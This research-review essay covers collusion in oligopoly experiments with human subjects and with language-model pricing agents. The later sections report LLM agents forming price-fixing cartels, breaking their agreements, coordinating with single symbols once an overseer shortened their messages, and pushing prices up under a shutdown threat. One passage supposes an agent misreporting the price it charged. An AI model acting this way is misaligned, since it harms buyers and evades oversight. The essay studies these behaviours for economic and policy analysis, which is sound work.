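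The experiment is a better test of imitation than of Stigler's argument. No group came close to colluding, which is usual with four firms, so there was no cartel that better information could have helped sustain, and Huck and colleagues couldn't check whether subjects punished cheating. Testing Stigler's argument would require markets with two firms, where people often do collude.

The effect of more information also depends on what the information is about. In an earlier Cournot experiment, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) found that people competed less when they knew more about demand and costs, but competed more when they knew more about rivals' quantities and profits. Subjects who understand the market can work out how to respond to rivals, so they have less reason to copy whoever is doing well.

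Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, separated rivals' quantities from their profits. They compared three ways a person might learn in a three-firm Cournot market:

- copying the most profitable firm, which leads to the competitive outcome;
- following the "exemplary" firm, whose choice would be best for everyone if all firms made it, which leads to collusion;
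- forming beliefs about rivals and responding to them, which leads to the Nash outcome.

Each of their three information treatments was meant to favour one of these, and subjects largely behaved as expected. According to Huck and colleagues, output was highest when subjects saw each rival's quantity and profit, though not significantly higher than when they saw only the rivals' total. Subjects competed slightly less when they saw individual quantities but not profits than when they saw both. This is what we'd expect if seeing profits encourages firms to copy each other and seeing only quantities helps a firm lead by example, but the differences are small.

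The way information is presented can affect how much people compete, even when the information stays the same. Huck and colleagues describe an experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Vriend in which every subject could learn the same facts. They tended to compete more when the display emphasised rivals' actions and profits over the structure of the market.

Copying may not last. *From Imitation to Collusion* describes a Cournot experiment of 1,200 periods in which subjects saw each firm's quantity and profit but didn't know how the two were related. Their markets became highly competitive within 50 periods, as Vega-Redondo's theory predicts. But output began to fall after 100 periods and eventually reached strongly collusive levels. Researchers who run shorter experiments could therefore mistake an early phase for the lasting effect of information.

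### People forgive more when signals are noisy

The prisoner's dilemma allows a more direct test of the argument that firms need to detect cheating, since two players often do cooperate in it. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, gave both players the same imperfect signal about what had happened in each round of an indefinitely repeated game. Players earned less when the signal was noisier, as Stigler's argument implies.

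However, noise reduced players' earnings less than theory suggests. They earned less than the theoretical maximum when the signal was fairly clear, but more than that maximum when it was very noisy. The strategy that best described their behaviour was to compare the latest signal with a single threshold to decide whether to cooperate or punish.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three conditions with the same payoffs. In the first, players saw each other's past actions exactly. In the second, both players saw the same noisy signal, and in the third, each player saw a private noisy signal. With private signals, a player can't be sure that the other has seen anything suspicious. People sustained cooperation in all three conditions, but their strategies were more complex and more lenient when signals were noisy.

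Leniency makes sense when signals are unreliable. Suppose a player wrongly appears to have cheated in 10 percent of rounds. A partner who punishes forever after one bad signal will end cooperation after 10 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. If the partner waits for two bad signals in a row, cooperation lasts 110 rounds on average. But waiting also means that a player who really does cheat can do so more often without being punished.

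Reacting quickly can therefore help or hurt collusion. With good information, it leaves a cheat less time to profit, but with noisy information a firm may start punishing after too few signals. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had pairs of subjects set quantities while seeing only a noisy price. Fast reactions, which usually help collusion, did not help in this setting.

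### What happens when one agent can't see the other

Keppo and colleagues removed the rival's past prices from one agent's prompt in their two-firm logit market, while the other agent still saw both firms' prices. Across ten runs, the average price fell from 1.80 (22 percent above the Nash price) to 1.58 (7 percent above), and the price index fell from 0.73 to 0.23.

They interpret this as a failure of monitoring, and one part of the result fits that interpretation well. In the run they describe in detail, the informed agent settled at a price of 1.55 and the uninformed one at 1.60. The theory implies that the informed agent has the stronger reason to undercut, because its rival can't see it do so.

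But these two agents never had a high price to cheat on. The uninformed agent chose 1.60 at the start, because it lacked data, and stayed there. The informed agent tried 1.65 in round 7, got no response, and later began charging 1.55. Its most profitable one-round response to a price of 1.60 would have been about 1.53. So the informed agent seems to have given up on getting its rival to raise its price and taken advantage of the fixed price instead. The remaining 7 percent may also come more from the uninformed agent's first guess than from weak collusion. The average price varied little across the ten runs (its standard deviation was 0.007), which suggests the other runs ended in much the same way.

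The uninformed agent also had more information than it used. Demand in this market has no random element, so in any round where its sales fall while its own price stays the same, its rival must have cut its price. If both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.62, the other loses 30 percent of its sales. However, an agent that doesn't know the demand function might not draw the right conclusion.

Hiding the rival's price had a similar effect with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. The average price fell from 2.31 to 2.09, or from 57 percent to 42 percent above the Nash equilibrium price. Keppo and colleagues count this as confirmation.

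But both prices are above the monopoly price of 1.92, so the firms probably earned more after the change. If each firm had charged the average price, its profit would have risen from 0.239 to 0.318, and the profit index from 0.14 to 0.83. Buyers paid less, but the market moved closer to the monopoly outcome, so it's hard to say that the cartel weakened.

Keppo and colleagues ran only the asymmetric case, in which one agent sees its rival and the other doesn't. They present the result as support for the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing algorithms. But such a rule would take the data away from every firm. Two uninformed agents might compete harder than one informed and one uninformed agent, or their prices might drift upwards together, as with the trial-and-error firms described earlier.

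### Hiding prices from both agents

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) hid prices from both agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They mainly compared two kinds of agent in a market with identical products. One kind sets a price every period after reading a list of up to 100 past periods that includes the rival's prices. The other reads a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, gives a set of probabilities from which a program draws its prices. Pairs that read the list left buyers 15 percent of the gains from trade, while pairs that read summaries left them 95 percent.

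This comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility because the agents also differ in how they answer and how often they decide. Bichler and colleagues therefore varied these features separately in the logit market, running each version five times. The table shows the price index over the last 100 periods.

| Rival's price | History | Agent's answer | Decides every | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
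| Visible | full list | any price | period | 0.97 |
| Visible | full list | one of 21 prices | period | 1.09 |
| Visible | full list | probabilities over 21 prices | period | 1.07 |
| Visible | full list | probabilities over 21 prices | 50 periods | 1.04 |
| Hidden | full list | any price | period | 0.56 |
| Visible | summary | any price | period | 0.53 |
| Hidden | summary | any price | period | 0.31 |
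| Hidden | summary | probabilities over 21 prices | period | 0.24 |
| Hidden | summary | probabilities over 21 prices | 50 periods | 0.14 |

When agents could see a full list that included the rival's prices, neither the form of the answer nor the time between decisions lowered prices. Hiding the rival's price nearly halved the index by itself, and so did replacing the list with a summary. The versions limited to 21 prices use slightly different benchmarks, so small differences between them and the other versions mean little.

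The five runs with hidden prices varied widely around their average, from 0.25 to 0.93, while the five with everything visible ranged from 0.92 to 1.01. At least one pair therefore kept its price close to the monopoly level even though neither agent could see the other's price. The summary lowered prices more consistently, with all five runs below the range for full visibility.

The summary has a large effect even though the agent can still see its rival's prices. It has one row for each price the agent has charged, with the agent's average sales and profit at that price and the rival's average price at the time. This hides most of the order of events. An agent can no longer see that its rival cut prices one round after it did, so it can't easily learn that one firm's cut leads the other to cut, or tell which firm cut first. A shorter record didn't have this effect. Agents that saw only the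 last five periods in full, and chose from the 21 prices, had an index of 1.13.

The agents' notes also changed. Bichler and colleagues counted notes with phrases about the rival, such as mentions of price wars or of how it might respond. Such phrases appeared in 98 percent of notes when everything was visible, 82 percent with the summary alone, 45 percent with the rival's price hidden, and 3 to 6 percent with both restrictions. An agent naturally writes less about a rival it can't see, so the counts don't prove that thinking about the rival kept prices high.

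The low prices look like competition, not confusion. Bichler and colleagues calculated how much the two firms could gain in total from their best one-round price changes. With both restrictions, the gain was between 0.8 and 2.8, compared with a Nash profit of about 22 per firm. In the high-price versions it was between 14 and 18, so each firm passed up an immediate gain of roughly a third of its Nash profit.

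Bichler and colleagues didn't run a deviation test, so we don't know whether the agents expected retaliation or had stopped looking for a better price.

Hiding prices probably had such a large effect because it makes a high price harder for agents to reach in the first place. When prices are visible, a rival can see an increase and take it as an invitation to raise its own price, and the first agent can see whether it does. When Keppo and colleagues' informed agent tried 1.65, its rival couldn't see that it was offering to charge more. The critical discount factor alone doesn't explain the size of the effect, because even agents that can't see their rival's price can detect a cut from their own sales.

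Tran and Yu have more direct evidence that poor information weakens punishment, though it comes from their trading market. Traders there earn more together if each trades cautiously, so trading aggressively is equivalent to cutting a price. When Qwen3-8B agents were told to punish a rival for trading aggressively, they responded by becoming more aggressive themselves, by 0.34 on a scale where the Nash level for two traders is 0.71. When the agents saw only the total of all orders, which includes random orders from other traders, the response was 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The agents also punished rivals that had done nothing wrong, as in Green and Porter's model. Because the agents were told to punish, the result shows that noise can stop enforcement from working, but it doesn't show that agents with clear information would enforce high prices without being told to.

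### The better-informed agent doesn't always win

Bichler and colleagues also paired different kinds of agent in the market where products were identical, cost was 0.10 and buyers would pay up to 0.36. They ran each pairing only once, so the results are examples rather than estimates.

Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full list with an agent that had a summary and answered in probabilities. When both saw their rival's prices, the market price ended at about 0.36. The agent with the full list kept its price at the maximum, while the agent with the summary repeatedly charged one step less, took all the buyers each time and earned 66 percent of the profit. When the agent with the summary could not see its rival's price, the market price averaged 0.26 and moved in cycles. That agent still earned 71 percent of the profit. It had learned from its own sales that high prices were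 profitable, because the better-informed agent kept returning to the top of the range.

In another pairing, both agents named a single price, but one had a summary instead of the full list. When the agent with the summary could see its rival's price, it earned 86 percent of the profit and the market price was 0.28. When it couldn't, it earned 25 percent and the market price was 0.25. In both pairings, as in Keppo and colleagues' results, prices were lower when one agent couldn't see the other, but which agent benefited varied.

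Adding agents may also weaken collusion less when they can see each other's prices. Three agents that saw the full list of prices ended at an average market price of 0.26, and four kept it at the maximum of 0.36. Bichler and colleagues caution that these were single runs and don't measure the effect of market size.

Seeing rivals' prices had the opposite effect on conventional learning programs in the same market. A program given its rival's price can calculate what each other price it could have charged would have earned, so it can easily find a profitable undercut. Pairs of programs that did this reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000. Visible prices can therefore speed up competition or support high prices, depending on how the player uses them.

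### Nobody seems to have shown agents their rivals' profits

No experiment with language model agents appears to have tested Vega-Redondo's argument. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Keppo and colleagues, agents see their rivals' prices but not their rivals' profits. The same is true in *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models that includes a two-firm pricing market. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 agents that set quantities see the market price, total output and their own profit. With three firms, an agent can't tell from this which rival is doing best, so it can't copy that rival.

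The logit market would be a good place for a test. Two firms with the same costs and quality face the same total demand, so their profits differ only through their own prices:

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\frac{(p_i-c)\,e^{-p_i/\mu}}{(p_j-c)\,e^{-p_j/\mu}}.$$

The expression $(p-c)\,e^{-p/\mu}$ is largest when $p=c+\mu$, which is 1.25 here. As long as both firms charge at least that much, the cheaper one earns more. For example, if both charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70, it earns 0.355 and its rival earns 0.272. Agents that copied the more profitable firm and occasionally tried new prices would therefore drift down to 1.25. This is below the Nash price of 1.47, and each firm would earn about 55 percent of its Nash profit. The price they drift to is the same for any number of firms.

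People's behaviour suggests agents might not go that far. Huck and colleagues' subjects copied quantities much more readily than prices. But those subjects knew how demand worked, and language model agents usually don't, so they may be more inclined to copy a rival that earns more. However, an agent that reasons about why its rival earns more might realise that copying that rival would start a price war.

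The omission also makes it harder to compare the agents with people. The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, for example, saw every rival's profit. If that encouraged copying, part of the gap between their four-firm markets and groups of four language model agents could come from differences in what the students and the agents could see.

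## How much does communication add?

A firm that sees its rivals' prices knows what they did last round, and talking to them may also tell it what they intend to do next. Fonseca and Normann found that prices rose in all 24 of their laboratory markets once subjects could chat, even though their messages were not binding. Language model agents also agree on prices when they have a private channel, but few experiments measure how much difference the agreements make.

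### Why talk can matter when it changes no payoff

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to send and aren't binding. Such messages don't change the incentive to undercut, but they let firms settle on one of the many prices that patient firms could sustain.

Communication can also help a firm avoid the loss from raising its price before its rivals do. In the two-firm logit market, a firm that raises its price alone from the Nash level (1.47) to the monopoly level (1.92) earns about 0.118 per round instead of 0.223 until its rival follows. In the four-firm version, the same move cuts its profit by more than three quarters, from about 0.081 to 0.019. Firms that agree to raise their prices in the same round avoid this loss, as long as they trust each other. Communication should therefore be more valuable in larger groups, although each firm also has to trust more rivals.

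Firms can also use messages to warn rivals how they will respond to a price cut, so rivals don't have to cut prices to find out. After a cut, firms can ask for an explanation or agree to resume colluding.

Some theorists expect this last use to backfire. A price war hurts the firms that start it, so after a price cut they may all prefer to talk and return to the high price. A firm that expects forgiveness has less to lose by cheating. But Fonseca and Normann cite an experiment by Cooper and Kühn in which price agreements were even more likely when players could renegotiate.

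### Price-setting firms gain most in groups of four

Most of Fonseca and Normann's groups played 29 rounds without chat and then 24 rounds with it. The monopoly price was 100 and the Nash price was practically zero, so the price index is the selling price divided by 100.

| Firms | Selling price, no chat | Selling price, chat | Gain from chat | Average length of an agreement to charge 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
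| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 10.8 rounds |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 16.0 rounds |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 4.3 rounds |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 3.6 rounds |

When firms could chat, prices still fell as the number of firms grew, but much more gradually. Eight firms that could chat charged slightly more than two firms that couldn't.

The gain from chat was largest with four firms. Pairs already charged fairly high prices without it, while groups of six and eight had trouble keeping their agreements. But the statistical support for this pattern is weak. With only six markets of each size, the difference in gain between two and four firms was borderline (p = 0.055), and the gains with six and eight firms did not differ significantly from the gain with two.

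The averages also hide large differences between rounds and groups. In the six-firm markets with chat, the selling price was 99 or 100 in about half of the rounds and 0 or 1 in about a fifth.

Practice doesn't explain the higher prices in the second phase. Fonseca and Normann had some four-firm groups play both phases without chat, and their average price rose only from 2.8 to 5.7.

The eight-firm result is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk only helps firms choose an equilibrium. With a continuation probability of only 5/6, the trigger strategy can't sustain any collusion among eight firms, yet they averaged 55 with chat. Some subjects probably kept their word even when breaking it would have earned them more, or expected others to keep theirs.

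### Quantity-setting firms gain more as the group grows

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a similar comparison in Cournot markets with 180 participants. The price was 100 minus total output, each unit cost 1, and every game lasted 24 rounds. Some groups could chat throughout and others never could.

The profit indices in the table are calculated from the average profits that Fonseca and colleagues report. "Full collusion" means that every firm produced within one unit of its share of the monopoly output.

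| Firms | Profit index, no chat | Profit index, chat | Extra profit per round, all firms | Full collusion, no chat | Full collusion, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 168 | 23% | 63% |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.93 | 841 | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | −0.17 | 0.87 | 1,308 | 0% | 49% |

Six firms that could talk colluded almost as well as two. Part of the growing gain from communication comes from the benchmarks, because six competing firms earn less in total than two and so have more to gain from an agreement. On the measure of full collusion, four-firm markets again gained the most.

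Cheating does less damage in a Cournot market than in one where firms set prices, which may be why the larger groups held together. When one price-setting firm charges 99 and the rest charge 100, the rest earn nothing. In the earlier Cournot example with no costs, when one of four firms cheats, the other three still earn 391 each instead of 625, so they can wait while the group deals with the cheating.

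In both experiments, two firms had the least to gain from talking. This may explain why real cartels often turn up in industries with many firms. Two firms that already keep prices high without talking have little reason to risk a fine. Fonseca and Normann illustrated this by assuming that firms would talk only if it raised the price by more than an expected fine of 50. Under that assumption, the share of markets that would form a cartel was highest with four firms.

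### Conversation works better than announcements

Firms can signal their intentions without a conversation, for example by announcing a future price. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) compared non-binding price announcements with free communication, mainly in markets of two and three firms. According to Fonseca and colleagues' summary, free communication led to near-monopoly prices throughout, while announcements had a moderate effect with two firms and no effect with three.

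A firm can use an announcement to suggest a price, but its rivals can't discuss it, object to it or promise to follow. This may matter more with three firms because each needs assurance from two others. Earlier experiments found that one-sided announcements tend to lose their effect over time, whereas conversation among all the firms can keep prices high.

In the chat logs from Fonseca and Normann's markets, people usually proposed a price of 100 straight away, and in 14 of the 24 groups everyone charged it in the first round of chat. Some groups took turns instead, with one firm charging 99 and taking all the buyers while the others charged 100. Nobody cheated on the turn-taking, even though in theory it requires slightly more patience than a common price does.

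In the Cournot markets, the words that distinguished each group size included "25" for two firms, "12" for four and "8" for six, which are roughly each firm's share of the monopoly output. People in six-firm markets also referred to individual firms by letter more often, probably to scold someone who had produced too much.

Threats were rare, and subjects often made them only after someone had cheated. Human agreements in these markets therefore depended less on explicitly stating a punishment than one would expect from the trigger strategy.

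### People often forgive cheating

In the price-setting markets, a firm could earn much more by cheating on an agreement. When all eight firms charged 100, each earned 3,750 in a round. If only one firm cut its price to 99, it earned 29,700. Yet from one round to the next, eight-firm groups kept to a common price of 100 about 78 percent of the time, and four-firm groups about 95 percent.

Fonseca and Normann examined rounds in which the selling price fell from 100 to 99 and counted 19 genuine cases of cheating. In eight of these, the price was still at least 99 in the next round. One cheat offered to charge 100 next time while its rival charged 99, so that each would have had a turn at the lower price.

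Forgiving a firm that cheats can preserve an agreement, but it can also encourage more cheating. One eight-firm group charged 100 for 12 rounds before firm A cut its price to 99. Firm G threatened a price war, A apologised, and everyone agreed to carry on. A then cheated again, as did three other firms over the next few rounds. A single round at a price of zero came too late to restore the agreement, and the price averaged 38 over the remaining seven rounds.

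Agreements can also persist after communication ends. In another set of four-firm markets, subjects could chat in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price fell from 89 to 67, still far above the average of 6 in four-firm groups that had never chatted. Closing a channel may therefore prevent much less collusion than never opening one. Language model agents could show the same effect if their notes still contain the agreement, or if the price history leads them to expect everyone to keep to it.

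### Messages in a market with five sellers

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave language model agents a communication channel without suggesting that they use it to collude. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded metal over 30 rounds. In a double auction, sellers and buyers both name prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer offers at least what a seller asks.

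Each lot cost a seller \$80 and was worth \$100 to a buyer. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it in the next round.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | 451 (381 to 521) | 613 (385 to 919) |

The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. Sellers who could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Agrawal and colleagues also had another model rate the sellers' written plans for signs of coordination, and the ratings were higher when sellers could send messages. But the difference in trade prices is small, and the intervals overlap.

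Messages didn't clearly help the sellers either. Their average profit was lower with messages, though here too the intervals overlap. They seem to have lost sales by asking for too much. Dividing total profit by the average margin implies that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and 79 without.

The benchmark in this experiment is less informative than a Nash price. Agrawal and colleagues treat \$90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But the sellers have five lots to sell at any price above \$80, and the buyers want five lots at any price below \$100, so every price in between balances supply and demand. A trade price slightly above \$90 could mean the sellers bargained a little better than the buyers.

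Monitoring the channel had a clearer effect on prices than removing it. In a separate condition, the researchers warned sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluding sellers would lose their licences. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, every seller's messages were limited to five characters. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a down arrow. The average trade price was 86.24, clearly below the price with unmonitored messages. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the shorter messages, so the warning may have had the larger effect.

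Pressure from the chief executive outweighed both. When the chief executive told sellers in a message that they would be shut down unless they kept their margins healthy, the average price rose to 96.26, or 96.16 with the overseer present. The message also said that management was tracking their average sale price, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for a higher price even without help from its rivals.

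### Price floors by round 3

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in a market closer to those in the human experiments. Each game had three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost, and each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

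This is about as fast as the human groups that agreed on a price in their first minute of chat. It also shows that language model agents can form explicit agreements in groups of more than two, at least when they run on similar models.

The agents without a private channel used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but firms selling the same product at cost would also charge identical prices, and Anthropic doesn't give the price levels. We can't tell how much the private channel added. It may have raised prices a lot, or only helped the agents reach sooner the prices they would have reached anyway by watching the board.

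Communication can also lead agents to coordinate on a bad outcome. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. An agreement among similar agents could break down the same way if they all cheat in the same round.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs tests whether AI agents can run businesses. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location. They can email each other, so they can propose a cartel without prompting from the researchers.

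Andon Labs' results vary greatly from one model to the next:

| Arena games in 2026 | Models | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| June, 5 games | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July, 6 games | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| September, 4 games | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | none |

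The June results come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Because five games are few, Andon Labs also ran 24 of its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier Claude models had.

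Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, and a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

By September, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 had considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. It could have colluded just as easily as its predecessor, which had done so in every game. So a communication channel doesn't have a fixed effect on language model agents. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, by contrast, every human group charged more once its members could chat.

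Describing price fixing as wrong doesn't reliably stop a model from considering or proposing it. Fable 5 called it unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered a pricing agreement later in the same run. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price fixing could break US antitrust law but later proposed price floors.

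These games show how often agents form cartels, but not how much the cartels cost buyers. Measuring that would require comparing the prices with those in games where the same models can't email each other.

### Do agents keep their agreements?

In one July game, where every agent paid \$1.50 a bottle for drinks, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than \$2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to \$2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). If a cent were enough to win every customer from two rivals, Sol would go from earning 65 cents a bottle on a third of sales to 64 cents on all of them.

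TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the July runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Without knowing how many truces each model made, we can't tell which was least trustworthy, because a model that makes more truces has more to break.

The Arena's incentives also make agreements unusually fragile. Notes on the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Andon Labs*, report that the prompt told agents they were competing and threatened to shut down those that underperformed. If later games used a similar prompt, rank mattered to the agents as well as profit. A cartel that earns each of three agents another \$1,000 leaves their ranking unchanged, but an agent that undercuts the other two can move into first place. Huck and colleagues showed that firms trying to beat each other's profits compete harder even without a chance to talk.

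An agent told only to maximise its own profit might be more reliable. Anthropic's agents had that goal, but Anthropic doesn't report how long they kept to their price floors or how they reacted when someone broke one. So the best evidence that agreements can survive with little punishment still comes from people. Their agreements often lasted many rounds in small groups but only a few in large ones.

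Agents could also find it easier than people to keep an agreement, because a language model agent can copy its promise into its notes and reread it before every decision. But GPT-5.2's notes about matching a rival's price cuts had little effect once its goal no longer included future profit, so a written promise may not be enough when breaking it is profitable.

### Would talk matter most in medium-sized groups of agents?

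For people, the gain from communication depends on how well firms collude without it and how well they keep agreements made with it. There is already evidence on the first factor for one language model, DeepSeek. Without communicating, Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents reached the monopoly price in groups of three, but fell well short of it in groups of four and further short in groups of five. Communication could therefore add a lot to the profits of the larger groups but nothing to those of the three-agent groups.

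If communication allowed every group to reach the monopoly price, the gain from it would be greatest with five agents, as in the Cournot experiment. The gain would peak at a smaller group size only if larger groups often broke their agreements, as in Fonseca and Normann's price-setting markets.

The logit market is more like the Cournot markets in this respect, even though its firms set prices. Suppose four firms charge the monopoly price and one makes the most profitable cut. The other three still earn about half of what they did before, because some buyers prefer their products. If the larger human groups broke up because of the damage from cheating, language model agents in this market should find it easier to keep an agreement, and the gain from talk should keep rising beyond four firms, whereas in a market with identical products it should rise and then fall.

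None of these experiments with language models shows how the effects of group size and communication combine. Agrawal and colleagues used five sellers throughout, and the agents in the Arena could always email each other. Anthropic varied group size from three to eight and ran games with and without a private channel, but it did not publish prices by group size.

How much communication adds may also depend on whether agents can see each other's prices. If they can't, messages could add more, because an agent can propose a price increase that a rival would otherwise miss. But an agent could also agree to a price of 2.15, charge 2.14 and report that it had charged 2.15. Collusion may still be possible in theory. Fonseca and Normann cite a model by Harrington and Skrzypacz in which firms with private prices and quantities sustain collusion by announcing their sales, although nothing binds them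 to tell the truth.

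## How does the length of the game affect collusion?

A firm that expects to keep competing for a long time has more to lose from a price war, so collusion should be easier in longer games. But the "horizon" of an experiment can mean at least five things:

- a last round that the players know about in advance;
- a continuation probability, so that any round might be the last;
- prompted patience, where an instruction tells an agent how much to care about future profit;
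- the number of rounds that the market actually runs, whether or not the players know it;
- the number of past rounds that an agent can see when it chooses a price.

Experiments often change only one aspect of the horizon, such as how patient the players are or what they know about when the game will end. Keppo and colleagues gave their patient agents a discount factor but didn't tell them when the game would end. Fonseca and Normann told their student participants the rule for ending the game, but not how patient to be.

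### Why collusion should unravel from a known last round

Suppose two firms in the logit market know they will compete for exactly ten rounds. In round 10 they have no later profits to protect, so each charges the Nash price of 1.47. In round 9 both know they will charge 1.47 in round 10 whatever happens now, so neither can reward or punish the other, and they charge 1.47 in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

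Economists call this reasoning backward induction. When the single-round game has only one equilibrium, backward induction rules out collusion in every round, however patient the firms are. In theory, this holds for a game of 1,000 rounds as well as for one of ten.

A firm gains very little from each step of the argument, though. If both firms charge the monopoly price for nine rounds and the Nash price in the tenth, each earns about 3.26 in total. A firm that undercuts one round early gains about 0.075, or 2 percent. If both firms follow the argument back to round 1, each earns 2.23, about a third less than 3.26.

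A random ending avoids the problem because the firms never reach a round that they know is the last. With a continuation probability of 0.9, a game also lasts ten rounds on average, but the firms can expect as many more rounds in round 50 as in round 1, so the threat of a price war does not weaken as the game goes on.

The continuation probability still has to be above the critical discount factor for firms to sustain collusion. It was too low for Fonseca and Normann's eight-firm groups, even with 20 certain rounds at the start. Those firms can't sustain collusion from round 20 onwards, so if they reason backwards, they would undercut in round 19, then in round 18, and so on.

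Backward induction also requires each firm to be sure that its rival reasons this way. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt can restore cooperation. If there is some chance that one player copies the other's last move, both may do best to cooperate until the last few rounds. This could matter for language model agents, which usually lack information about what kind of player they face.

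### People defect near the end, and earlier with practice

In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published an experiment in which students played 25 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. As they gained more experience, they planned to defect earlier.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one in which more than 200 students each played 20 to 30 finitely repeated games. Most players settled on a threshold rule, cooperating with a cooperative partner up to a certain round and then defecting. With practice, the threshold moved to earlier rounds, as it would if players were slowly discovering backward induction.

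But the players didn't behave as if they had worked out the whole argument. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in the opening round of any finite prisoner's dilemma, whatever its payoffs or length. Embrey and colleagues found that payoffs and length significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also uses a learning model for each subject to simulate what slows the unravelling. The trend is towards no cooperation in the very long run, but subjects rarely get that far in a laboratory session.

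Human subjects can therefore be quite collusive for most of a market with a known last round, especially if they are new to it. Language model agents normally start each market with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't learn from experience to defect sooner, but their training data includes many explanations of backward induction.

### When does a random ending make people more cooperative?

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that people cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when the ending was random than when it was known, even when the average length was the same. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) reproduce the cooperation rates in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. In games with a continuation probability of 3/4, which last four rounds on average, people cooperated 38 percent of the time. In games that they knew would last exactly four rounds, they cooperated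 21 percent of the time. For an average of two rounds, the rates were 27 percent with a random ending and 10 percent with a known one. When there was certain to be only one round, cooperation was about 10 percent under both rules.

Normann and Wallace (2012), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, compared a known end, an unknown end and two random endings with different continuation probabilities, and found that the ending rule had no significant effect on cooperation rates. Experience could explain why their result differs from Dal Bó's. Dal Bó's subjects played many separate games and could learn what each ending rule led to, whereas people playing a long game for the first time may not think about its end until they are close to it.

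People also respond to how long their earlier games happened to last, as Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) note, citing work by Mengel and colleagues. A run of short games should not matter to someone who knows the continuation probability, but it evidently does, so two groups with the same probability can behave differently because one happened to get shorter games.

In experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2011, cooperation took hold only above a threshold higher than the critical discount factor. One way to calculate it is to suppose that a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to follow the trigger strategy or to charge the Nash price forever. Write $\pi^S$ for the profit of a firm that keeps its price high while its rival undercuts. Starting with the high price is then worthwhile when

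$$\delta\;\ge\;1-\frac{\pi^C-\pi^N}{\pi^D-\pi^S}.$$

If firms in the two-firm logit market can choose only the monopoly price or the Nash price, the critical discount factor is 0.21 and this higher threshold is 0.54. An experimenter who chooses a continuation probability of 0.4 might find no collusion even though collusion is an equilibrium.

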